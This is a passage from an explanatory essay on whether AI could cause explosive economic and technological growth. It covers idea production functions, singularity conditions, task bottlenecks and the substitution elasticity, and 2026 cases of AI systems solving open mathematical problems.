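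Erdil and Besiroglu took r to be 0.32, based on the work of Bloom and colleagues, so α must exceed 0.68 for growth to explode. Machines and buildings now earn about 40 per cent of income, which makes the sum of α and r about 0.72, well below 1. If AI and robots could do all human work, and land and other fixed resources earned 10 per cent of income, α would be about 0.9 and the sum about 1.22. Growth would then explode even if ideas kept getting harder to find as fast as they have in the United States.

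Automating only research would have a weaker effect. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research would speed up the change but might not produce it alone. This is because the research loop with fixed hardware needs an r above 1, while the production loop can grow by building more machines.

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, raises several objections to Erdil and Besiroglu. One is that the outcome of such models depends too heavily on the exact value of α. If technology is constant, growth eventually stops when α is even slightly below 1, but output goes to infinity when α is slightly above 1. This is a fair criticism of models without technological progress. When research is included, any α above 0.68 is enough for explosive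 growth, so the result doesn't depend on one exact value.

This depends on r staying near 0.32. The essay predicts that r will fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough, because adding more workers of any kind brings diminishing returns. If r fell to 0.1, α would have to exceed 0.9, which leaves little room for land, energy and other inputs that investment can't easily expand. The historical data cover too narrow a range to show whether r would fall that far.

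The essay also argues that increasing returns in one business don't add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria might invest its profits in making pizza more cheaply, but people would tire of pizza and buy hamburgers, and only some ideas for making pizza help with making hamburgers. This resembles Young's theory that research is spread over ever more products. The evidence on chips and crops counts against that theory as an explanation of the past, but the spreading of research could matter more in an economy that added new products much faster.

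The last objection is that demand would limit growth. People are the final consumers and have only 24 hours a day, and an economy that used machines merely to build more machines would produce things nobody wanted. The Foundation for American Innovation therefore doubts that output could grow by 30 per cent a year for long, and expects AI to bring a large but temporary acceleration. This argument is stronger for consumption than for innovation. Governments, companies or machines could keep paying for research and space travel after ordinary consumers had all they wanted, and the foundation accepts that the feedback loop might work for scientific knowledge. It also notes that a discovery such as a cure for cancer can be made only once, so a society that makes such discoveries faster will run out of them sooner.

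α describes what happens when all the inputs that investment can buy grow together, but on a finite planet they must eventually stop growing. Further progress would then depend on the research loop with fixed hardware, and that loop slows down if r is 0.32.

### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, even if software research never became self-sustaining. To illustrate this pace, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would take place in late 1925, people would walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

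Their argument depends on how fast research effort could grow. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year in 2025, because the efficiency of running AI was rising about tenfold and the computing capacity for running it about 2.5-fold. At first this adds little to the world's total, because AI does little of the research. Once AI contributes as much as people do, its growth rate largely determines how fast total effort grows.

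The idea production function implies how fast research effort would have to grow to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. With λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4, if research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 1.25 per cent a year, or about 3.5-fold in a century. To achieve the same gain in ten years, research effort would have to multiply by about 2.2 each year, or roughly 2,700-fold over the decade.

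MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much more than that. They think training runs could use about 10,000 times as much computation before reaching limits on power and other inputs, probably within a decade. In their moderate scenario, which has no software feedback loop, AI research effort rises 100-billion-fold over ten years. With a feedback loop, it rises 10^16-fold. By the same equation, the moderate scenario would produce about five centuries of progress.

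These figures leave a wide margin for error, and some of it is necessary because the exponents come from increases in research effort of perhaps a hundredfold, and λ could be much lower for a billion AI researchers than for a million people. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect uneven progress, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

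Even a surge that fit a century of technological progress into a decade would last only as long as AI research effort kept multiplying. In the example with 2,700-fold growth in effort, technology would be growing by about 24 per cent a year when the decade ended. If research effort then stayed constant, that growth rate would halve in less than two years and halve again within another four.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

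In the standard equation, dA/dt is proportional to a power of A. Growth is exponential if the power is exactly 1, and any higher power leads to a finite-time singularity. Ord shows that the equation allows only a few forms of growth because it uses powers. Other equations give a Type I explosion, which grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date.

The simplest example is:

dA/dt = A log A

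Here the growth rate is log A, which rises with A. Let B = log A. Then dB/dt = B, so B grows exponentially and A grows as the exponential of an exponential. If A starts at 10, it reaches about 500 after one unit of time, 25 million after two, and 10^20 after three. Despite this rapid growth, A is finite at every date and can keep rising forever.

Whether an equation leads to a singularity depends on how long it takes to climb through all the levels. Write the equation as dA/dt = f(A). At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from A_0 to infinity is:

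t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A_0 to infinity

If this integral is finite and f(A) is positive at every level on the way, A reaches infinity at time t*. Ord calls the first requirement the blow-up condition.

- For f(A) = A² and a start at 1, the integral is 1, so A becomes infinite after one unit of time.
- For f(A) = A, the time needed to reach level A is log A. This has no upper limit, so there is no singularity.
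- For f(A) = A log A, the time needed grows as log(log A). It rises extremely slowly, but it also has no upper limit.

Ord suggests that A log A could arise, for example, if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the group grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its size. Ray Kurzweil, a writer on the future of technology, preferred this form in 2003 because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world. But the form requires a fine balance, which even a small fishing-out effect would upset.

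The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at all levels up to infinity, so no measurement over a limited range can establish that a singularity is coming or rule one out. An r above 1 today is evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 is evidence against one, but returns could later fall or rise. Growth can also keep accelerating without ever producing a singularity. If an AI's ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the third, and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year, yet it would be finite at every date.

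### Generation time

In all these equations, improvement is continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, developers need to design, train and test an improved system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time for one full round of improvement the generation time, and argues that it largely determines whether a singularity is possible.

Suppose a system at level A builds a successor at level A + A². Starting from 2, successive generations reach 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. In continuous time, growth in proportion to A² reaches infinity in a finite time. But if each generation takes a year, there are only ten generations in ten years, and ten finite gains can't add up to infinity. The same holds for any rule, however steep, and also if generations get shorter but never take less than some minimum time, such as a week.

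A singularity therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, described how this could happen in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers take over the work of doubling computer speed, and that they run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third half a year:

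2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

After four years, the computers would be infinitely fast.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, found that a singularity doesn't require generation times to halve, but that improvement must still exceed a threshold. If the tenth generation of machines is ten times as fast as the first, and the hundredth is a hundred times as fast, the generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the tenth generation is a hundred times as fast as the first, and the hundredth is ten thousand times as fast, the times shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. With a first generation of two years, the singularity would come after about 3.3 years.

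Ord combines these results in a theorem. Let T_n be the length of the nth generation and ΔA_n the gain it brings. Technology has a singularity if and only if both of these are true:

- the times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + ... add up to a finite number;
- the gains ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + ... add up to infinity.

The proof has three cases. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, and each brings a finite gain, so technology is still finite at that date. If the gains add up to a finite number, technology has a ceiling however many generations there are. If the times add up to a finite number and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, and technology passes every level within that time.

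Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose that generation times shrink as 1/n while each generation multiplies A by 2^A. Growth is extremely fast, but there is no singularity. Now suppose that the times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, while the nth generation adds just 1/n to A. There is a singularity, about a century away if the first generation takes a year.

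Generation times almost certainly can't shrink to zero. Ord notes that some rounds of improvement take decades, such as replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips, while preparing a better training run takes months. An AI can rewrite the software that manages its own work in seconds, but it soon runs out of useful changes to make unless something else about it changes too, so a complete round of improvement has to include some slow steps. An intelligence explosion would therefore normally take the form of faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, which is a rare special case in the continuous equations.

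### From acceleration to plateau

Growth in Solomonoff's example eventually becomes exponential if no generation can take less than a month. The first five generations take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks, so computers are 32 times as fast after a little under four years. From then on, speed doubles every month. It has risen about 260,000-fold by the end of the fifth year, and would have risen more than 10^23-fold by the end of the tenth. Growth this fast would probably meet some physical limit within a few years.

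Ord expects an explosion to go through phases of this kind:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research and generations get shorter, so growth accelerates.
3. Generations reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential at a machine pace.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and growth slows to a halt.

This sequence assumes that each generation improves AI by a fixed percentage. If each generation added a fixed amount instead, the third phase would be a steep straight line. The gains per generation could also start to shrink before generations reached their minimum length, and then the third phase might not occur.

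Ord represents the final phase by subtracting a second term from the growth equation:

dA/dt = f(A) − h(A)

At first h(A) is close to zero, so growth looks explosive. As A rises, h(A) catches up with f(A) and growth stops. h(A) could stand for the approach to a perfect design or for the strain of managing an increasingly complicated system. It could stop growth well short of the best possible intelligence, for example at the limit of one kind of chip or algorithm.

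The idea production function includes no such ceiling, so the plateau in Ord's account is an added assumption. The assumption is reasonable, but the mathematics of self-improvement doesn't determine how high the plateau would be.

### Explosions and endless innovation

If there is a limit to technological progress, explosive growth would reach it sooner. Suppose that physical law allows technology to become at most 1,000 times better. Of the growth paths in the opening table, which all start at 2 per cent a year, the explosive path would reach that limit in about 97 years, the exponential path in about 345 and the straight line in about 50,000. All three civilisations would end up with the same technology, but the explosive one would go longest without further progress.

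An explosion could also affect how far technology advances before progress stops. A civilisation with a shrinking population might never produce enough researchers to reach technological maturity, but a short period of automated research could get it there. However, an explosion might stall at the limit of its first designs, and the civilisation would then advance further only if its AI systems or people could find a different approach.

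Innovation can also continue forever without an explosion. With β = 3 and fixed computing capacity, technology that starts out growing by 10 per cent a year would be 14 times better after a thousand years and about 450 times better after a million. Its growth would never stop, but it would be negligible for nearly all of that time.

Even a completed singularity would not necessarily mean endless progress, because that depends on what A measures. If A is the average number of tasks an AI completes between mistakes, an AI that gets 99 per cent of tasks right scores about 100, one that gets 99.99 per cent right scores about 10,000, and one that never fails scores infinity. Ord points out that an infinite A would then mean only that the AI has mastered that set of tasks, so on this measure improvement ends at the singularity.

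Technology can grow forever at a steady positive rate only if r stays at or above 1 at every level or computing capacity grows forever. In the case with β = 3 and 10 per cent growth, computing capacity grows by 20 per cent a year. After a thousand years it would be about 10^87 times larger, a factor greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

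## Models of bottlenecks: what the tasks left to humans do to growth

The finding that growth explodes once AI performs 13 per cent of tasks assumes that the tasks left to people wouldn't hold back the rest. Many economists think they would. If production needs every task, and plenty of one hardly makes up for a shortage of another, the tasks left to people could still limit how fast the economy grows, even if machines did most of the work.

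The usual example of a weak link is the rubber seals, or O-rings, on the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made them brittle. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains how Kremer built a theory of economic development on the idea of weak links.

### What infinite productivity in some tasks is worth

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, every task is a weak link that can limit output, however productive the other tasks become. When σ is 0.5, productivity across tasks combines in the same way that the speeds of a journey's stages combine into its average speed. If a six-hour trip includes a three-hour flight, an infinitely fast plane cuts the trip to three hours, which only doubles the average speed.

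Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive the gain for any σ. They divide the economy into tasks that AI performs infinitely well, with output Y_1, and all other tasks, with output Y_2. Total output is:

Y = (α_1 Y_1^((σ−1)/σ) + α_2 Y_2^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weights α_1 and α_2 reflect the importance of each group. With σ below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the first term shrinks to zero as Y_1 goes to infinity. In a competitive economy, that term's share of the sum in brackets equals s, the share of spending that went to those tasks beforehand. Its disappearance leaves 1 − s of the sum, and output rises by this factor:

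(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, making software infinitely productive would raise output by only about 2 per cent. Work that people could do remotely on a computer earns perhaps a third of national income. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, making all of that work infinitely productive would multiply output by 1.5^0.43, a gain of about 19 per cent (they give 18). Doing the same for 95 per cent of all tasks would multiply output by about 3.6.

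The table shows the factor by which output rises. The 50 per cent row includes Charles Jones's calculation, reported by Conversable Economist, that replacing half of all inputs raises output by 19 per cent. This matches a σ of 0.2.

| Share of spending on perfected tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33 per cent (cognitive work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
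| 50 per cent | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95 per cent | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 100 per cent | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

For software, σ hardly matters. For 95 per cent of tasks, it makes the difference between doubling output and multiplying it by thousands.

Jones and Tonetti offer two kinds of evidence for a low σ. The first is the many studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. A review of them puts the elasticity at about 0.3, and more recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. These are upper limits for σ, because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks. The second is the share of US business income that goes to computers, which rose from 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have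 risen. But nobody has observed how an economy would adapt if a third of its tasks suddenly became free.

The formula also keeps the output of all other tasks fixed, which implies that displaced workers stay idle. Suppose instead that cognitive workers, other workers and machines each earn a third of income, and that the cognitive workers all move into the remaining human jobs and do them equally well. With σ at 0.3, output would then rise by 48 per cent instead of 19. This would still be a one-time increase in the level of output, with no lasting effect on its growth rate.

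### The difference between nearly all tasks and all of them

For growth to last, machines have to keep taking over new tasks. Aghion and colleagues model an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The share left to people approaches zero but never reaches it. A fixed number of workers concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, so the labour available for each one grows exponentially, and so does output. In one simulation, growth settles at a steady rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks they still do are scarce and essential.

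The same process could sustain research. If machines take over a fraction q of the remaining research tasks each year, and λ is 1, the long-run growth rate of technology becomes:

g = (n + q/(1−σ))/β

Here n is again the growth rate of the number of researchers. With q at 2 per cent, σ at 0.3 and β at 3, technology would grow by about 0.95 per cent a year if the number of researchers stayed constant. If that number shrank by 0.5 per cent a year, technology would still grow by about 0.8 per cent, so a falling population need not lead to a plateau. These results hold only if the machines' output on the tasks they already perform grows faster than the effective human contribution, which means by more than 2.9 per cent a year with a constant number of researchers.

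It also requires an endless supply of ever smaller human tasks. If the human share of research shrank by 2 per cent a year, people would be doing about two billionths of it after a thousand years. If research consisted of a million equal tasks, the last one would be due for automation after about 700 years.

Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If automation stops for good with some tasks left over, technology ends up at a higher level than it otherwise would have, but its growth rate falls back to λn/β. If machines take over every task in production, Aghion and colleagues find that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. If machines take over every task in research, technology reaches a finite-time singularity, provided that β is below 1 in the simplest version of their model. An economy that has automated 99.9 per cent of tasks could therefore grow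 very differently from one that has automated them all.

This sharp division depends on σ being below 1. If σ were exactly 1, automating a large enough fraction of tasks could produce a singularity, as in the models with a threshold of 13 per cent.

### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation has contributed to growth so far. They describe their March 2026 draft as preliminary and warn that its numbers may change.

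In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines when these become cheaper. At the moment of switching, the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. TFP growth is therefore the sum of two parts:

- a baseline, made up of people's improvement at given tasks and any other source of productivity;
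- the share of income that goes to machines, multiplied by how much faster machines improve than people.

For US private business between 1950 and 2023, the baseline works out to −0.1 per cent a year at most. Machines earned 35 per cent of income and improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, which added about 1.3 points to annual growth. The two add up to the measured TFP growth of 1.2 per cent a year, allowing for rounding.

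The calculation requires the share of tasks that machines had taken over at each date, which no statistical agency measures. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. They asked it to list 100 or more tasks that an industry has needed since at least 1950 and that people could in principle do, and then to estimate how far machines had taken over each one by various dates. For private business, the estimated share was 33 per cent in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. These estimates imply that machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

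Jones and Tonetti then find that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, TFP growth would have been at least 87 per cent lower. Better machines would have kept cutting the cost of the tasks already automated, but the other two-thirds of tasks would have limited output.

With σ at 0.1, the loss falls to 57 per cent, still most of the growth. The result depends much more on ChatGPT's estimates. If tasks passed to machines at half the estimated rate, the minimum advantage of machines over people would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the calculation would no longer show that automation mattered much. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to check its consistency.

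### Three endings

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with λ at 1 and β at 3. Automation raises output, part of that output pays for research, and research improves machines so they can take over more tasks. They run two versions of the model. In the historical version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in US private business. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

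Because past data can't show whether the last few tasks will resist automation, each version has three possible endings.

| Human share of tasks in the long run | Historical pace | Pace of the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches zero at a definite date | Growth eventually explodes | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| Approaches zero but never reaches it | Growth rises slowly towards 19 per cent a year | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
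| Stays above a fixed minimum | Growth rises, then falls towards 0.5 per cent a year | Growth rises much faster, then falls towards 0.5 per cent a year |

At the historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In 2060, people are 13 per cent richer than they would be if growth had stayed at its initial rate. The paths to the three endings look the same for about 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth in that period which ending was coming. At the computer industry's pace, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040.

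These numbers have already changed. In an earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti, people were 19 per cent richer than the trend by 2060, and slides that Jones presented in May 2026 show growth of 13 per cent in 2040 in the faster version. The general pattern of slow acceleration followed by very different outcomes has stayed the same.

The figure of 19 per cent a year also depends on population. Jones and Tonetti sum up the strength of the feedback from output to research and back in a number, Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If it is below 1, income per person eventually grows at this rate:

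g = Φn/(1−Φ)

At the historical pace, Φ is 0.95. If population grows by 1 per cent a year forever, as assumed, the formula gives 0.95/0.05 × 1 per cent, or 19 per cent. With a constant population, it gives zero.

Φ is also so close to 1 that small errors matter. The paper's rough formula for it is (0.5 + 1.43 × the automation rate)/3, with the rate in per cent a year. A rate of 1.7 per cent gives 0.98, and 1.8 per cent gives 1.02. Estimates from ChatGPT are surely not accurate to a tenth of a percentage point. So at the historical pace, the model gives a fairly robust forecast of slow growth for the next few decades, but not a reliable one of whether growth later explodes or fades.

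The 0.5 per cent in the last row is also an assumption. Jones and Tonetti chose it by introspection as the rate at which people get better at the tasks that machines never learn. If people didn't improve at all, output per person would stop growing. In this scenario, human enhancement would eventually do more for growth than better machines.

### Objections to slow acceleration

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) comments on an earlier draft of the paper and doubts that it will change optimists' minds. One objection is that research in the model improves all machines in fixed proportions, whereas in practice companies would direct their research at whatever was holding production back. As other tasks became cheaper, the remaining ones would take a growing share of spending, and the reward for automating them would rise.

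A possible reply is that companies have always had this incentive. Weak links earn high returns because they are scarce, so inventors since 1950 have had good reason to work on them, and the historical automation rate already includes the results. This reply is weaker for a future in which the reward is much larger and population no longer limits the number of researchers.

Coey also proposes adding "digital workers" to the model, meaning AI systems that companies could produce in any number to make up for slow-growing human labour. But in Jones and Tonetti's model, machines already completely replace workers at any task they can do, so adding digital workers changes the result only if they can do tasks that other machines can't. Likewise, self-improving AI makes a large difference only if it also takes over new tasks, such as physical work.

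The pace of automation is therefore the main point of disagreement. Coey argues that the last few years of AI progress should make economists reconsider parameters they fitted to older data. The blog Bayesian Investor goes further, predicting growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. It argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to show the effect. It also predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, and argues that Jones and Tonetti's model should produce similar growth under this assumption.

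Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for several more decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and looking after a confused patient with dementia at night. Jones also points to self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since some completed a US government desert race in 2005. This is good evidence that automating the last few per cent of a physical job can take a long time. But engineers didn't have general-purpose AI for most of those years, so the delay may be a poor guide to the next 20.

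Bayesian Investor also argues that σ will stop mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. This is partly right, because a task that robots perform can grow with the rest of the economy. But if energy or land becomes the scarce input instead, the same formula applies, and σ again determines how far abundance elsewhere can make up for the shortage.

The blog points out that some human tasks may not be needed for expansion. If people insisted on human nurses and athletes, these services would take a growing share of spending and hold down measured economic growth, but they would not stop machines from designing better engines. Bottlenecks in research itself are therefore a separate question.

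### Weak links in research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the same reasoning to a laboratory with a fixed budget. How much AI speeds up the laboratory's work depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how good it is at them, and how strongly the other tasks hold back progress.

A small improvement in machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of the laboratory's spending. If that share is 30 per cent, making the machines 10 per cent more productive speeds up progress by about 3 per cent. As machines get better, their share of spending falls, so each further improvement matters less. Benjamin Jones calls this effect the "marginal returns to intelligence", borrowing the phrase from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic.

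The model also implies an upper limit. If AI were infinitely good at a share γ of research tasks and useless at the rest, it would speed up research by this factor, compared with a laboratory that had only human researchers:

(1/(1−γ))^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.3, perfect AI would make research 2.7 times as fast if it covered half of all tasks, 27 times as fast if it covered 90 per cent, and about 720 times as fast if it covered 99 per cent. These gains exceed those for the economy because the laboratory can move its whole budget to the tasks that still need people. But with γ fixed, the speed-up happens only once, and if β is above 0, growth would then slow again as ideas became harder to find.

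The limit also depends on how broadly we define the goal. AI may be able to do almost all the work of finding a protein's structure. Developing a cancer drug also requires researchers to identify the mutation, find a compound that acts on it without serious side effects, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. Even if AI did the early steps perfectly, most of the waiting time could remain.

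Human researchers might also lose their funding before machines can replace them. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues model inventions that need a first step by machines and a second by people. As AI speeds up the first step, new inventions displace old ones sooner, so each one earns profits for a shorter time. In the extreme case, paying people to do the second step is no longer profitable for companies, and growth tapers off. Public funding could prevent this, since there would still be ideas to develop but too little profit in developing them.

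### When the research is on AI

AI research could have unusually few weak links, because so much of it is done on computers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI research could accelerate indefinitely with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of computers. The model separates improvements in capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing capacity.

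Neither rising efficiency nor rising capability is enough alone. If efficiency rose without limit while capability stood still, the tasks left to humans would cap research at the same limit as in Benjamin Jones's laboratory. If capability rose while efficiency stood still, a fixed number of AI workers would be spread over more and more tasks. Total research could never exceed what people and that fixed AI workforce could do together, and it would gradually slow as new ideas became harder to find.

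An explosion therefore requires efficiency returns and capability returns to both be above 1. Efficiency returns are the r of the earlier models, measured by the cost of running AI. Capability returns are the number of times the upper limit set by human tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Tadepalli combines several studies to estimate that AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Research staff at leading AI laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by that of the second (0.92/0.86) gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

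Capability is harder to observe because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It measures how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Since 2023, it has doubled about every 131 days. Longer tasks are rarer, and from the distribution of task lengths Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. After excluding progress due to more computing power, and with σ at 0.61, Tadepalli calculates capability returns of 3.45.

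| Measure | Central estimate | 95 per cent interval | Share of simulated draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 per cent |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 per cent |
| Both | – | – | 49 per cent |

The simulation draws each input at random from a range of plausible values, 200,000 times. Tadepalli stresses that 49 per cent is a share of these draws, not the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws. The evidence on efficiency is also the weakest. One study, based on the prices of AI models, implies a 3.2-fold improvement each year. Another, which retrained old models with and without later innovations, found an improvement of only about 9 per cent a year that didn't depend on model size. With the lower figure, efficiency returns would be about 0.1,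 and an explosion would be impossible.

Tadepalli's figures, including the effect of more computing power, imply that AI takes over about 92 per cent of the remaining human work in AI research every year, compared with Jones and Tonetti's 1.7 per cent for US business in the past. Part of the gap reflects real differences between digital and physical work. But METR's figures come from 96 software and research tasks with completion times that people could measure. Choosing a research direction or managing a laboratory for several years may not fit on the same scale. If such tasks are hard to automate, capability returns could be much lower than 3.45.

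The model's most serious omission is the computing capacity needed for experiments. It counts only the capacity that runs AI workers, but AI researchers also need computers to train and test new systems. With a fixed stock of computers, experiments could become a bottleneck of their own, because even a million extra researchers would add little if they all had to wait for the same machines. Existing estimates of how far researchers can make up for a lack of computing capacity range from not at all to quite easily. Better software could also reduce the computing capacity each experiment needs, which would ease the problem but might not remove it.

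The model also leaves out training compute, the computing capacity developers use to create new AI systems. In practice, training, experiments and AI workers all run on the same chips, so using more for one leaves less for the others.

Other omissions make an explosion look less likely than it may be. In the model, an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as a more efficient worker, and people's share of tasks never reaches zero. Full automation would remove the capability condition, but the efficiency condition would remain, and it fails in 44 per cent of the draws.

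### Weak links that are not human

Production could still have bottlenecks after machines had taken over every human task. Aghion and colleagues illustrate this by comparing computers with power plants. The fastest computer of 2016 did about 10^11 times as many calculations per second as Colossus, a British code-breaking machine from 1943. Power plants became only modestly more efficient over roughly the same period, and thermodynamics limits how much more they can improve. If production needs both computation and power, power will increasingly limit output.

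A superintelligence might perfect 95 per cent of tasks while physical law prevents any improvement in the other 5 per cent. With σ at 0.3, output would rise to about 3.6 times its starting level, the same as if only people could do the remaining tasks. But machines could do these tasks, so the economy could keep growing by building more machines and the power plants to run them. This growth would require no further innovation, and it could continue only as long as there was more energy and material to use.

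## Observation: what AI systems doing research have shown so far

Models of automated research rely on assumptions about how much machines could contribute. In 2026, AI systems did enough research for people to start checking those assumptions, mainly in mathematics, computer science and AI development.

Some problems stay unsolved for decades because nobody has put enough work into them, and a large number of machine researchers should be able to solve these. Others may have no solution. Until somebody finds an answer, it is hard to tell which kind a problem is.

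### Famous problems that AI solved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof that smooth flows always stay smooth, or that some do not. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), OpenAI published a solution on 8 September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. Together, the agents ran for about 880,000 hours, as many as one person would work full-time in about 440 years. The computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to infinite speed.

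They may have had a head start. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. If Buckmaster is right, the 88 hours show how fast AI can work out a promising approach, but not how fast it can find one. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof that speeds can become infinite even without an outside force, as Terence Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

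In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Many of the best mathematicians had long failed to solve either problem, but that was poor evidence that the answers were out of reach. It is less clear what people had lacked, because AI added more researchers who were also faster and may have been better at some parts of the work.

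Results in mathematics probably make problems in other fields look more solvable than they are. A conjecture is settled whether it turns out to be true or false, and the Clay Institute would have paid for either answer about fluids, but an engineer who wants a better battery needs the answer to be yes. Some of the new theorems also establish limits. In early November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The theorem shows that no quantum computer can exponentially reduce the amount of data that must be read to answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs.

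Successes are also easier to see than failures. OpenAI announced new results on old problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports that the company released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October. What these results imply about unsolved problems in general depends on how many others the systems tried and failed to solve. Solving 300 out of 500 would suggest that most stuck problems had lacked only effort, but if the systems tried 50,000, the rest might be much harder or have no solution within reach. In late November, several of the Clay Institute's problems were still open, including P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

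### Barriers that fell by very little

Solving a famous problem does not always bring a large improvement. Two standard problems in computer science are finding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero (3SUM) and finding the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network (all-pairs shortest paths). With the usual methods, the number of steps grows with the square of the list's length for 3SUM and with the cube of the number of points for shortest paths. Computer scientists assumed for decades that no method could lower these exponents, and they based many other results on that assumption.

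*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both assumptions. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. The exponent for 3SUM falls from 2 to 1.9992, and the exponent for shortest paths from 3 to 2.9995. For 3SUM on a list of a trillion numbers, the lower exponent saves about 2 per cent of the steps. It would halve the steps only for a list of about 10^376 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. These figures ignore fixed overheads, which could easily make the new method slower for any list that a real computer could hold.

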